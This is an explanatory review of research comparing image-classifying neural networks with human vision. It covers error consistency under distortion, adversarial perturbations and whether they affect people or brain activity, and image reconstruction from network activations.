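An average over all the distortions also mixes easy images with ones that nobody can recognise. The distortion settings don't help to separate them, because a blur of 5 pixels can't be compared directly with a contrast of 5%. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts 65 distortion conditions from modelvshuman on a single scale of human difficulty. Each condition is one distortion at one strength, with answers from about four people.

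They first converted each person's accuracy a to a logit:

logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

This stretches the scale near 100%, so that a fall from 95% to 90%, which doubles the number of errors, counts for more than a fall from 55% to 50%. They then calculated an effect size called Glass's delta:

Δ = (mean logit with distortion − mean logit without distortion) / standard deviation without distortion

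On undistorted photographs, the mean logit was 2.14 (about 89% accuracy) and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that lowers accuracy to 75% gives a logit of 1.10 and a Δ of about −3.7. One that lowers it to 50% gives a logit of 0 and a Δ of about −7.6. Because every condition uses the same standard deviation, the scale doesn't depend on how much people differ on a particular distortion.

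Xu and colleagues sorted the 65 conditions and the undistorted images into four groups by fitting a set of bell curves to the scores. They named three of the groups near, far and extreme "OOD", for out of distribution. That term usually describes images unlike a network's training images, but here it refers only to how hard the images are for people.

| Group | How well people do | Models with the most human-like errors |
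|---|---|---|
| Reference | About as well as on undistorted images | Too few errors for a useful comparison |
| Near | Moderately worse | Vision-language models and CNNs, ahead of ViTs |
| Far | Much worse | Vision-language models and ViTs, ahead of CNNs |
| Extreme | At chance | Left out of the comparison |

(The introduction gives CNNs and ViTs in the opposite order, but the detailed results and the abstract agree with the table.)

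The comparison covered 31 models. The vision-language models were versions of CLIP and a similar model called BLIP, not chatbots that answer questions about pictures. For each distortion, Xu and colleagues averaged a model's error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model agrees with people as well as people agree with one another.

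In the near group, ViTs made more human-like errors than CNNs only on blurred images. In the far group, the CNNs' error consistency with people fell almost to zero for blur and noise, but at low contrast they were about as consistent as the other models. ViTs did especially well on the eidolon distortions, and vision-language models did especially well on blur.

However, matching images by human difficulty doesn't equalize the models' accuracy. ViTs were often more accurate than the other models on easy images, and CNNs often failed badly on hard ones. In both cases, a gap between the models' accuracy and people's would lower the highest possible error consistency. The change in ranking between the near and far groups may therefore partly reflect how many errors the models made rather than which images they failed on. The families also aren't entirely distinct, since the nine "ViTs" include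 EfficientNet, which is a CNN. The vision-language models had far more training data than most of the others, so their success may not come from language.

### Agreement between people

People don't all fail on exactly the same images, so the natural standard for a model's agreement with people is how often people agree with one another. Xu and colleagues describe this standard as a ceiling that no model approaches, although several models came close on misclassification agreement in the near group. The ceiling isn't a strict limit, because people sometimes guess, and a model that always gave the most common human answer could agree with individuals more often than they agree with one another.

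The level of human agreement that models are compared with also changes with difficulty. In the near group, error consistency between people was about the same for every distortion, and people often chose the same wrong answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortion makes certain pictures ambiguous, so that they mislead most people in the same way. In the far group, both kinds of agreement generally fell, and agreement on the wrong answer fell faster than error consistency. Low contrast was an exception, as people still largely failed on the same images but rarely agreed on what those images showed. In the extreme group, people showed little agreement for a model to match.

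Xu and colleagues also compared which categories people confused with which. These patterns depended more on how difficult the images were than on the type of distortion, which supports sorting the images by difficulty. But the easy conditions produced so few errors that some of the similarity among their patterns may be accidental.

### What matching errors would show

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann call making the same errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for using the same strategy. They compare it to how two sorting programs can follow different steps and return the same list. If a network and a person are about equally accurate but their errors overlap no more than expected by chance, they probably rely on different features. High error consistency would remove that evidence, but it wouldn't show which features they share, if any.

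One reason is that an image can be hard for two observers in different ways. Heavy blur spoils both the outline and the fur of a cat, so a person who relies on the outline and a network that relies on the fur may fail on the same photographs. Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that the CNNs made human-like errors in the near group because mild distortion leaves both shape and texture partly intact, so an observer using one can still give the same answers as an observer using the other. They also consider the possibility that people use texture more when an image is slightly degraded.

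Giving the same wrong label is more specific evidence than failing on the same image. If a person and a network both label a blurred bear a dog, something in the picture probably led both to that answer, but one could have used the outline and the other the colour. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the outline and the colour separately and see which change stops each from answering "dog".

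## Do changes that fool networks also affect people?

Blur and noise make an image harder for any observer to recognize. An adversarial perturbation targets a particular network, because an algorithm computes it from that network's weights. In a well-known example, a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then calls it a gibbon after a change too small for a standard image file to store. The two pictures look the same to a person.

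Such failures suggest that the network relies on something people don't. But the changed answer might come from a flaw in the network that has little to do with how it normally recognises pandas. People also only seem to be unaffected, and experimenters did not test this carefully until 2018.

### How an algorithm finds the perturbation

To make a network classify a cat as a dog, the algorithm calculates the gradient of the dog probability, which lists how a small change to each number in the image would affect that probability. It moves every number a little in whichever direction raises the probability, then recalculates the gradient for the new image and repeats. If a number moves further than a limit ε from its original value, the algorithm moves it back to that limit. With ε = 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a red value of 100 can end up anywhere between 98 and 102.

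These tiny changes have a large effect because they all push the score in the same direction. Suppose a score is the sum of n numbers, each multiplied by a weight of either w or −w. If every number moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by nεw. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only about √n εw. For an image with 150,528 numbers, √n is about 388, so the calculated perturbation moves the score about 388 times as far as random noise of the same size. A real network is more complicated than this sum, but it behaves much like one when the changes are very small.

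Perturbations computed for one network often fool others, including networks with a different architecture or training data. Experiments on people depend on this effect, called transfer, because nobody can calculate the gradient of a human brain. Researchers instead compute perturbations on networks and then show people the altered images.

### Robust and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that perturbations fool networks, and transfer from one network to another, because they change patterns that really predict an image's class. They define a feature f as any rule that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. In a two-class example, the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and each feature is scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

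- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero.
- It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an adversary picks the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image, so that y·f(x + δ) is as low as possible.
- It is useful but non-robust if it is useful on unaltered images but the worst perturbations push the average below zero.

For example, suppose an outline feature is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and a perturbation can shift it by at most 0.1. Its average agreement with the correct label is 1 normally and 0.9 in the worst case, so it is robust. A fine pattern has the right sign in 90% of images and the wrong sign in 10%, so its average agreement is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a perturbation can shift it by 3, its worst-case average is 0.8 − 3 = −2.2, and the pattern points to the wrong animal.

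Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features. Adversarial training discourages it from using the fine pattern.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

To test whether perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which almost every label looks wrong:

1. They took a training photograph, for instance of a dog, and chose another class, such as cat.
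2. They computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network call the photograph a cat.
3. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", although people would still see a dog.
4. They trained a new network on a full set of such images.
5. They tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

In one version they chose the new class at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule, so that all dogs might become "cats" and all cats "birds". The table shows accuracy on unaltered photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and from Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's labels into nine classes.

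| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. The fixed rule makes the test especially hard, because a network that learned to label dog outlines "cat" would mislabel real dogs.

A changed answer shows that a network is sensitive to a perturbation. Training a second network on the altered pictures and their new labels also provides evidence about what the first network had learned. Only the perturbation connected each picture to its new label in a way that could help the second network classify ordinary photographs. If the perturbation had exploited an accidental quirk of the first network, the second network would have learned nothing useful from it.

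The researchers also trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images. The architectures that learned more from these images were also easier to fool with perturbations made for the original network, as one would expect if perturbations transfer between networks because the networks share features.

### Flaws as well as features

Other researchers tested and challenged these results in a published exchange, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues responded in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). Gabriel Goh pointed out that a small perturbation can also nudge a robust feature. If a dog's outline scores −1, a perturbation towards "cat" might raise the score to −0.9. When the labels are random, that nudge is enough to link outlines to the new labels, so the new network might learn from outlines. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-rule version to exclude this.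 In that version, outlines are strongly associated with the wrong label, and a nudge of 0.1 can't reverse the association.

Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and new networks could not learn to classify from them. These perturbations seem to exploit flaws in the network. The team replied that they had never meant to deny that adversarial perturbations can exploit flaws as well as useful features. They added that Nakkiran's results fit the proposed link between transfer and useful features, because the perturbations that failed to transfer also gave new networks nothing useful to learn.

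Eric Wallace suggested that the second network might be copying the first, since the first network's behaviour determined the perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the result holds across architectures, so the second network can't be copying weights. It could be copying features, but that would help on real photographs only if the first network's features were useful there, which is what Engstrom and colleagues were claiming.

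Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used several methods to train networks on images containing mainly a classifier's non-robust features. On Tiny-ImageNet, a network trained with labels kept 65% of the accuracy it would have had with ordinary images, while a diffusion model kept only 14%. With images containing robust features, the network trained with labels kept 88% and the diffusion model 86%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. However, the features they tested came from a classifier trained on labels, so networks trained in other ways may learn different non-robust features.

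Li and colleagues also questioned a finding by Ilyas and colleagues that ordinary training on images with only robust features produces a fairly resistant network. When Li and colleagues used a stronger set of attacks, such networks showed limited resistance, and networks trained on the same images without labels showed hardly any.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirms that networks can learn from the seemingly mislabelled images, but distinguishes perturbations that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. Researchers therefore need to know which type a perturbation is before they can use it to infer what a network has learned.

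### Altered photographs at a glance

None of this shows whether people are sensitive to the same patterns. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people under conditions meant to make any effect easy to detect. They computed each perturbation against ten CNNs at once, because a perturbation that fools several networks is more likely to transfer to another. They also gave each CNN an initial layer that blurred the image as the eye does, more strongly away from the centre of gaze. This stopped the perturbations from relying on details people couldn't see.

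Each image appeared for about 65 milliseconds, followed by a mask of visual noise. Participants chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. People make mistakes on such short displays even with normal photographs, so a small influence can change their answer. The limit ε was 32, which made the perturbations visible, but the object was still obvious to anyone with time to look.

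Any visible noise might cause errors, so the researchers also showed each photograph with its perturbation flipped top to bottom. The flipped pattern has the same strength and kind of detail, but doesn't line up with the parts of the picture it was made for. It changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the aligned perturbations succeeded on 57% to 89%. People also made more errors with the aligned version than with the flipped one. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes.

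The flipped control doesn't rule out the possibility that an aligned perturbation covers up important parts of the animal, such as the edge of an ear, without making it look like anything else. Elsayed and colleagues tested this by showing objects for which both answers were wrong, such as an airplane perturbed towards "dog" when the options were cat and dog. Covering up parts of the airplane wouldn't favour either answer, yet in all three groups, people picked the intended class more than half the time.

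### Guessing the network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) removed the time limit and asked people to predict how a machine had labeled each image. Many of the pictures were fooling images, which are abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as objects. For example, one golden blob was labeled a "bagel". Others were altered digits, photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, and 3D objects with adversarial surface patterns.

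In every experiment, more than 80% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. The results were similar when the question was "What is this?", so people didn't need to think about machines to choose the network's label. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people distinguish between an image that resembles a bagel and one that appears to show a real bagel, while a classifier has to pick a label either way.

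Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that counting people who beat chance says little about how often they agree with the network. In the hardest task, people chose among 48 labels for each of 48 images, so a guesser would match the network once on average. Two matches counted as agreement, as did half of the cases with exactly one. By this rule, about 45% of blindfolded participants would "agree" with the network. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of matching answers:

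| Images and choices | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Images like television static, eight to choose from | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
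| Photographs with an altered patch, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Agreement was still above chance in every row, but much of it came from a few images. One pattern labelled "chainlink fence", for example, did look like a fence. In the 48-label task, the label people chose most often differed from the network's label for three-quarters of the images.

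How often people agreed with the network also depended on the answer options. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the patterns and gave people four labels for each. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 50% of the time. When the wrong labels also suited the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected by chance. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People evidently saw some resemblance to a volcano, but they saw as much resemblance to the other three. The network gave its own label more than 99% confidence when choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, including those alternatives.

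The choice of image had a similar effect. Each label had several fooling images, and a separate group of people picked the ones that looked most and least like the object. When the alternative labels were random, people agreed with the network well above chance on the most convincing images and below chance on the least convincing, although the network was equally confident about both. For new static-like images made to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18, agreement was at chance.

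A final experiment used patterns that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. Two networks chosen at random gave the same label over 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternative labels suited the pattern. People agreed with one another more than with the networks. An image that fools many networks therefore won't necessarily fool people.

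Zhou and Firestone suggested that the eye may not resolve perturbations that people can't decipher at all. If so, we can learn little from them about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail after changes that people easily see but disregard, such as a new colour or pose.

### Smaller perturbations and unlimited time

Fooling images don't contain a real object, and the altered photographs of 2018 were strongly perturbed and shown very briefly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether much weaker perturbations affect people who can look for as long as they like.

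Their first experiment again used brief displays, and aligned perturbations raised the error rate by roughly four to nine percentage points compared with flipped ones. The experiment had the same number of participants, class pairs and ε as the one by Elsayed and colleagues, and the two teams overlap, so it may not be independent evidence. In a version without a time limit, people telling cats from dogs made errors on 13.5% of images with aligned perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones, which suggests that some of the effect comes from covering up parts of the animal.

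The other three experiments used values of ε between 2 and 16. A person who sees a single photograph of a cat will still say "cat" despite a perturbation this small, so the researchers showed two versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a given class. Because both versions contain the same object, any consistent preference must come from the perturbations.

In Experiment 2, 389 people compared two versions of a photograph, such as one of a cat, with one version altered to look more like a cat to the networks and the other altered to look less like one. They preferred the more cat-like version. However, the alterations might simply have sharpened one picture and blurred the other, making the cat easier to recognize in the sharper picture.

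Experiment 3, with 396 people, made that explanation less likely. It used two versions of a photograph of something else, such as an omelette. One had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right, so the two patterns were equally strong and equally detailed. A sideways flip is also a stricter control than an upside-down one, because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to be more alike than the top and bottom. But flipping can still change how noticeable a pattern is. The images with the unflipped pattern did look more distorted, and people might have chosen whichever picture looked stranger. A further control experiment indicated that they did not.

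Experiment 4, with 389 people, tested more directly whether people were just choosing the sharper or stranger picture. People saw two versions of the same picture, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they picked the more cat-like version, and in others the more truck-like one. Someone who always chose the sharper or stranger version would choose the same one both times and score 50% overall. Instead, people's choices changed with the question, in the direction the networks predicted. The weakness is that people may interpret an odd question like "Which omelette looks more like a cat?" in different ways.

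The average bias was three to five percentage points above 50% in Experiment 2 and five to seven points above in the other two experiments. It grew with ε and was present for every class tested. The effect was statistically reliable in each experiment even at ε = 2.

### What so small an effect means

At ε = 2, people in Experiment 4 chose the predicted picture 52% of the time. A network that had played no part in making the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. One way to compare these numbers is to imagine that the perturbation decides some share d of the choices and the rest are coin tosses:

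share of predicted choices = d + (1 − d) / 2

The value of d is 4% for people and about 71% for the network. Inattentive participants move the human result closer to 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider that a minor factor.

The experiments can detect such a small bias because they combine many choices from nearly 400 people. The researchers found no sign that the average bias came from a few unusual images, and they did not find that people responded more to the most noticeable perturbations.

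The side-by-side comparison removes the influence of the main object and tests whether any trace of the perturbation remains, roughly as a decoder does for a network. The results show that human vision encodes some of the patterns that networks use, but not that people rely on them to name objects. When participants classified single images, they made relatively few errors even at ε = 16.

The shared sensitivity doesn't seem to depend on one architecture. Perturbations from a CNN and from an attention-based network both biased people's choices. When 396 people compared images altered using each network, they tended to choose the attention network's image as the better match to the target class. That network's perturbations followed edges more closely, and people tended to prefer images whose perturbations contained stronger edges, although the correlation was weak (0.16). Veerabadran and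 colleagues think networks and people are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

### Perturbations that people can see

Perturbations can affect people much more when they are generated with a different network. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 with those from adversarially trained versions of the same network. Participants saw one image for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and chose among nine animal categories.

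Here the limit applied to the perturbation as a whole instead of to each pixel. If δ_i is the change to number i, on a scale from 0 to 1, the size of the perturbation is

size = √(Σ_i δ_i²)

The largest change in the main experiments had a size of 30, equivalent to changing every number in the image by about 20 levels out of 255, though the limit also allows bigger changes in some places and smaller ones elsewhere. According to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the published version of the study, random noise starts to affect people's answers at a size of roughly 30, and two natural photographs typically differ by about 132. A change of 30 is still large for an adversarial perturbation, which Gaziv and colleagues say is typically 3 or less.

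Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, even at size 30. With perturbations of the same size from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. The result was much the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so a lack of time doesn't explain it. People were still less sensitive than networks, needing perturbations about twice as strong to be disrupted as much as another network trained the same way.

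The researchers could also steer people towards a chosen category. When they altered images towards it, people picked that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, with the same limit on the size of the change, had no such effect. The method also worked on arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, where people picked the target category 55% of the time.

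This result is compatible with the small but reliable effects that Veerabadran and colleagues found with ordinary networks, because naming a single image is a much less sensitive test than comparing two versions of it. The difference between the two kinds of network within one experiment is strong evidence that adversarial training makes a network rely on features closer to the ones people use. Images rebuilt from the activations of adversarially trained networks also tend to be easier for people to recognise.

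It is less clear whether these perturbations "fool" people. Elsayed and colleagues could say they had fooled their participants, because people with more time still saw the original animal. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, a perturbation may draw faint but real dog features onto a frog, so a person or network that answers "dog" could be describing the new picture correctly.

Averages also hide differences between people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used images generated along the boundaries between a network's classes to study why people see different things in the same image. It reports that networks can be matched to this variation with limited human data.

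### Effects on brain activity

The brain might respond differently to an altered image even if the image looks almost unchanged. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues tested this in three macaques. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps monkeys and people recognise objects. On the first day, they measured the responses of about ten recording sites to thousands of photographs. Overnight, they fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to those responses and used it to design perturbations that should raise activity at chosen sites without changing it at the others. The next day, they showed the monkeys the altered images.

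The perturbations moved activity in the intended direction by an average of 2.7 standard deviations of the sites' normal responses, about two and a half times the size of the unintended changes. One site normally produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, but averaged 514 when the perturbations targeted it. The network predicted larger effects than the researchers measured, so it modeled the monkeys' brains imperfectly. The altered images looked nearly the same as the originals to the researchers, but they didn't test what the monkeys or any human participants perceived.

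McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) studied models of the human brain instead in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*. They fitted 14 networks to existing brain scans of four people, so that each network predicted activity in regions that respond to faces, bodies or places. Their predictions were about equally accurate on ordinary photographs. But perturbations of size 5, which people in a pilot test could not detect, drastically changed the standard networks' predictions. The predictions of adversarially trained networks were much more stable.

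McNeal and Ratan Murty then enlarged the perturbations until they had a set effect on each network's predictions. The perturbations from adversarially trained networks made sense to people, but those from ordinary networks remained uninterpretable. For instance, raising the face region's activity as predicted by adversarially trained networks made images more face-like. The researchers take this as evidence that adversarially trained networks are better models of the brain, but they didn't scan anyone looking at the altered images.

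Their argument assumes that a change too small to see should barely affect the brain's response. The macaque results make this less certain, since images that looked almost unchanged produced very large responses at some sites. The two studies are hard to compare, because a brain scan averages over far more neurons than an electrode does, and nobody tested whether the changes to the macaque images were invisible. An unstable prediction may still be a sign that a network is unlike the brain, but confirming this would require recording the brain's response to the same altered image.

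## What does an image rebuilt from a network's activations show?

Reconstruction tests search for an image that produces the same activations in a network as a given picture, a process called inversion. If the rebuilt image of a cat looks like a cat, the activations seem to contain what people need to recognise one. But part of every rebuilt image comes from the search method, and different methods have led researchers to opposite conclusions about similar networks.

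### How the search works

To invert a layer, researchers take these steps:

1. They run a target image x_t, such as a photograph of a cat, through the network and record the layer's activations, g(x_t).
2. They choose a starting image, called the seed, which can be random noise or another photograph.
3. They run the seed through the network and calculate a loss, which grows with the distance between its activations and the target's.
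4. They calculate the gradient of the loss and move every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers it.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 with the new image, often thousands of times, until the loss stops falling.

A common version of the loss is

loss(x) = ‖g(x) − g(x_t)‖ / ‖g(x_t)‖ + λR(x)

The bars give the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. So the first term is the mismatch relative to the size of the target's activations. R(x) is the regulariser, a term that favours some images over others, and λ sets its weight.

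Suppose an image has only two pixels, x1 and x2, and a layer records only their sum. The target is (3, 1), so its activation is 4. From the seed (0, 0), the search has to raise the sum by 4. Both pixels affect the sum equally, so it raises each by 2 and ends at (2, 2). From the seed (4, −2), it raises each by 1 and ends at (5, −1). Both results match the target's activation. But the layer discards the difference between the pixels, so the search leaves x1 − x2 at its seed value, which is 0 in the first case and 6 in the second.

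With the regulariser R(x) = (x1 − x2)², which favours smooth images, the search ends at (2, 2) from either seed. With R(x) = (x1 − x2 − 2)², which favours a difference of 2, it ends at (3, 1), which matches the target exactly even though the layer kept no information about the difference. The seed or the regulariser fills in whatever the layer discards, so a regulariser that favours natural-looking images can make a layer seem to keep more information than it does.

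### Recognisable images from a smoothness rule

In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) inverted 20 successive stages of a close copy of AlexNet, using 100 photographs. They used two regularisers. One kept pixel values within a normal range, and the other, total variation, penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, much like (x1 − x2)² in the example.

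Images rebuilt from the convolutional layers looked like the original photographs but were fuzzier for later layers. Those rebuilt from the last few layers of the network contained similar parts in new arrangements. For example, the reconstruction of a flamingo photograph showed several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different positions and sizes. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that several layers keep photographically accurate information about the image.

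Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the regulariser's weight, λ, partly by how meaningful the rebuilt images looked, and made it 100 times larger for the late layers than for the earliest ones. At the last layer, the larger weight left an average mismatch of 8.5% between the activations of the rebuilt image and those of the original. The smaller weight reduced this to 5.3%, but they report that inversions with a much weaker regulariser barely resembled natural images, so the less recognisable images matched the activations better.

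*Deep Image Prior* (2017) replaced the smoothness rule with an untrained CNN that generates the image. The search adjusts this CNN's weights instead of the pixels, and the CNN's structure makes irregular fine detail hard to produce. Its inversions of AlexNet were much clearer than those made with total variation. Because AlexNet was unchanged, the extra clarity came from the new regulariser.

### Inversion without a regulariser

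Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, left out the regulariser. They altered one photograph to match the activations of another, the target, at the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. With an ordinary network, the result usually still looked like the starting photograph, although its activations were close to the target's. With an adversarially trained network, the result looked like the target, whichever photograph they started from. This also worked for targets from classes the network had never seen in training.

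For example, suppose a layer's activation is s + 100p, where s is the strength of a cat's outline and p is the strength of a fine pattern too faint for people to notice. The target image has s = 1 and p = 0, and the seed has s = 0 and p = 0. The search changes s and p in proportion to their weights, 1 and 100, so it ends near s = 0.0001 and p = 0.01. The resulting image has the same activation as the target, 1, but looks like the seed. If adversarial training reduces the pattern's weight from 100 to 0.1, the search ends near s = 0.99 and p = 0.1, and the cat's outline appears.

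Another experiment by Engstrom and colleagues fits this explanation. They limited how far the image could move from the seed. The ordinary network's activations came close to the target's after only a small change to the image, but the adversarially trained network's activations came close only when the limit was far larger than the perturbations used in its training. So adversarial training affected more than the network's response to tiny changes.

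### Asking people to match the images

Engstrom and colleagues judged the images by eye. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, recruited people online to judge theirs. For each network, they rebuilt 100 images from the activations of the second-to-last layer, starting from random noise. In one test, people saw a rebuilt image and chose whether it looked more like the target or the starting noise. In another, they matched each rebuilt image to one of three photographs, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

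People saw only images made without a regulariser. To compare regularisers, the researchers used LPIPS, a program that uses the activations of trained networks to estimate how similar two images look to people. LPIPS did the same task as people, choosing between the target and the seed. One regulariser favoured natural-looking images by requiring the activations to match even after slight changes to the image's colour, size and rotation. The other rewarded images for looking unlike the target. The table shows how often people or LPIPS picked the target.

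| ImageNet network | People, target or seed | People, three photographs | LPIPS, no regulariser | LPIPS, natural-looking | LPIPS, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 5.3% | 38.4% | 0% | 16.3% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 99.5% | 99.5% | 51.0% | 45.8% | 14.0% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 17.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 93.2% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 46.8% | 0.3% |
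| VGG-16, standard | 0% | 34.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, adversarial | 95.5% | 91.8% | 55.5% | 55.5% | 11.0% |

Three people took each survey. For the standard ResNet-50, the published average and spread imply that one person picked the target 16% of the time and the other two never did. The second test is more informative for standard networks, because a faint cat beneath heavy noise might look more like the noise seed than the photograph but would still help someone choose among three photographs. People did little better than chance on this test with standard networks, so the rebuilt images contained almost nothing they could use. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, people chose the right photograph 97% of the time, even when the three photographs were similar.

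The regulariser for natural-looking images raised the scores of two of the three standard networks, but did not consistently help the adversarially trained ones. The regulariser for dissimilar images lowered every network's score to 14% or less. That result needs some caution because Nanda and colleagues used LPIPS both to push the images away from the target and to score them. Scores based on LPIPS were also lower than those based on people's choices. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 without a regulariser, images were matched to the target about half the time using LPIPS, while people almost always picked the target. People might therefore have recognised some of the images that LPIPS rated as dissimilar.

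Adversarial training did not always produce recognisable images. On CIFAR-10, people picked the target for 96% of the images from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 but only 39% of those from a VGG-16. The two networks were about equally accurate, with and without adversarial perturbations. Ordinary changes to the training images, such as flips and rotations, raised the adversarially trained ResNet-18's score on the LPIPS measure from 30% to 77%, but standard networks scored at or near zero even with stronger changes.

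### Is it fairer to use no regulariser?

Nanda and colleagues argue that researchers should compare networks without a regulariser. In their view, a regulariser that favours natural-looking images makes networks seem too human-like, while one that favours images unlike the original makes nearly all networks fail, so the scores can't distinguish between them.

One of their own tests supports the first part of the argument. When the target was random noise, the regulariser for natural-looking images failed to reproduce it because it removed the fine detail that made up the noise. The reconstruction therefore reflected the regulariser as well as what the network had encoded.

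But a search without a regulariser isn't neutral either. In the two-pixel example, it kept the seed's difference between the pixels. In the example with the outline and the fine pattern, it mostly changed whatever affected the activation most. Nanda and colleagues say that the seed made no significant difference, but their results for a second seed are for the dissimilar regulariser, where most scores were already near zero, and both seeds were random noise. Engstrom and colleagues started from various photographs, so their experiments are better evidence that the seed matters little for adversarially trained networks.

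If a cat appears in an image rebuilt without a regulariser, that is still strong evidence that the information came from the activations, because random noise contains no cat and nothing in the loss favours one. A failure is harder to interpret. It proves that the network responds in nearly the same way to two images that look different to people, but not that the layer contains no information about the cat. In the example above, the layer's activation still depended on the outline, but there was an easier way for the search to match that activation.

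Leaving out the regulariser is therefore a sensible way to compare networks, provided the seeds and the search are the same. But this comparison doesn't measure what share of all the images that match the target's activations also look like the target to people. Even if a network does well in the ordinary search, a search for dissimilar images can still find some that match the target's activations. Nanda and colleagues describe passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for seeing as people do.

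The choice of regulariser also helps explain why the early inversions looked so promising. Feather and colleagues used no regulariser and found that people could not recognise images rebuilt from the late layers of standard networks.

### Training a decoder to rebuild images

Another method is to train a second network, on many pairs of images and activations, to predict the image from the activations. This network is a decoder like those that recover a single feature, but it outputs a whole picture. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained such decoders to minimize the squared error of the pixels. The best prediction is then the average of all the training images that could have caused the activations.

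Suppose again that a layer records only the sum of two pixels. If the training images with a sum of 4 are (3, 1) and (1, 3) equally often, the decoder returns their average, (2, 2), which matches neither image. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) attributes the blur in such decoders' pictures to this averaging. If the training images with that sum are always (3, 1), the decoder returns (3, 1) and so appears to recover a difference that the layer never recorded.

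Dosovitskiy and Brox found a clear case of a decoder adding information. They computed simple edge-based descriptions of greyscale photographs and trained a decoder to produce the colour originals from them. The descriptions contained no colour, but the decoder often coloured grass, trees and sky correctly because it had learned what colour such things usually are.

On AlexNet, though, the decoder recovered colours that it could not have predicted. When the researchers changed a red apple to green or blue, the picture rebuilt from the last layer had the new colour. The rebuilt image changed little when they removed the five largest class scores, so most of the information was in the small scores for the other classes. Mahendran and Vedaldi's method had lost the colours and positions when inverting these late layers.

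The decoder gives the most likely photograph for a set of activations, so it can use any clue that predicts colour in real photographs. Inversion can give any image that produces nearly the same activations, including one that no camera would produce. A layer can therefore encode the colours of ordinary photographs and still respond to an artificial image with the wrong colours in nearly the same way as to the original photograph.

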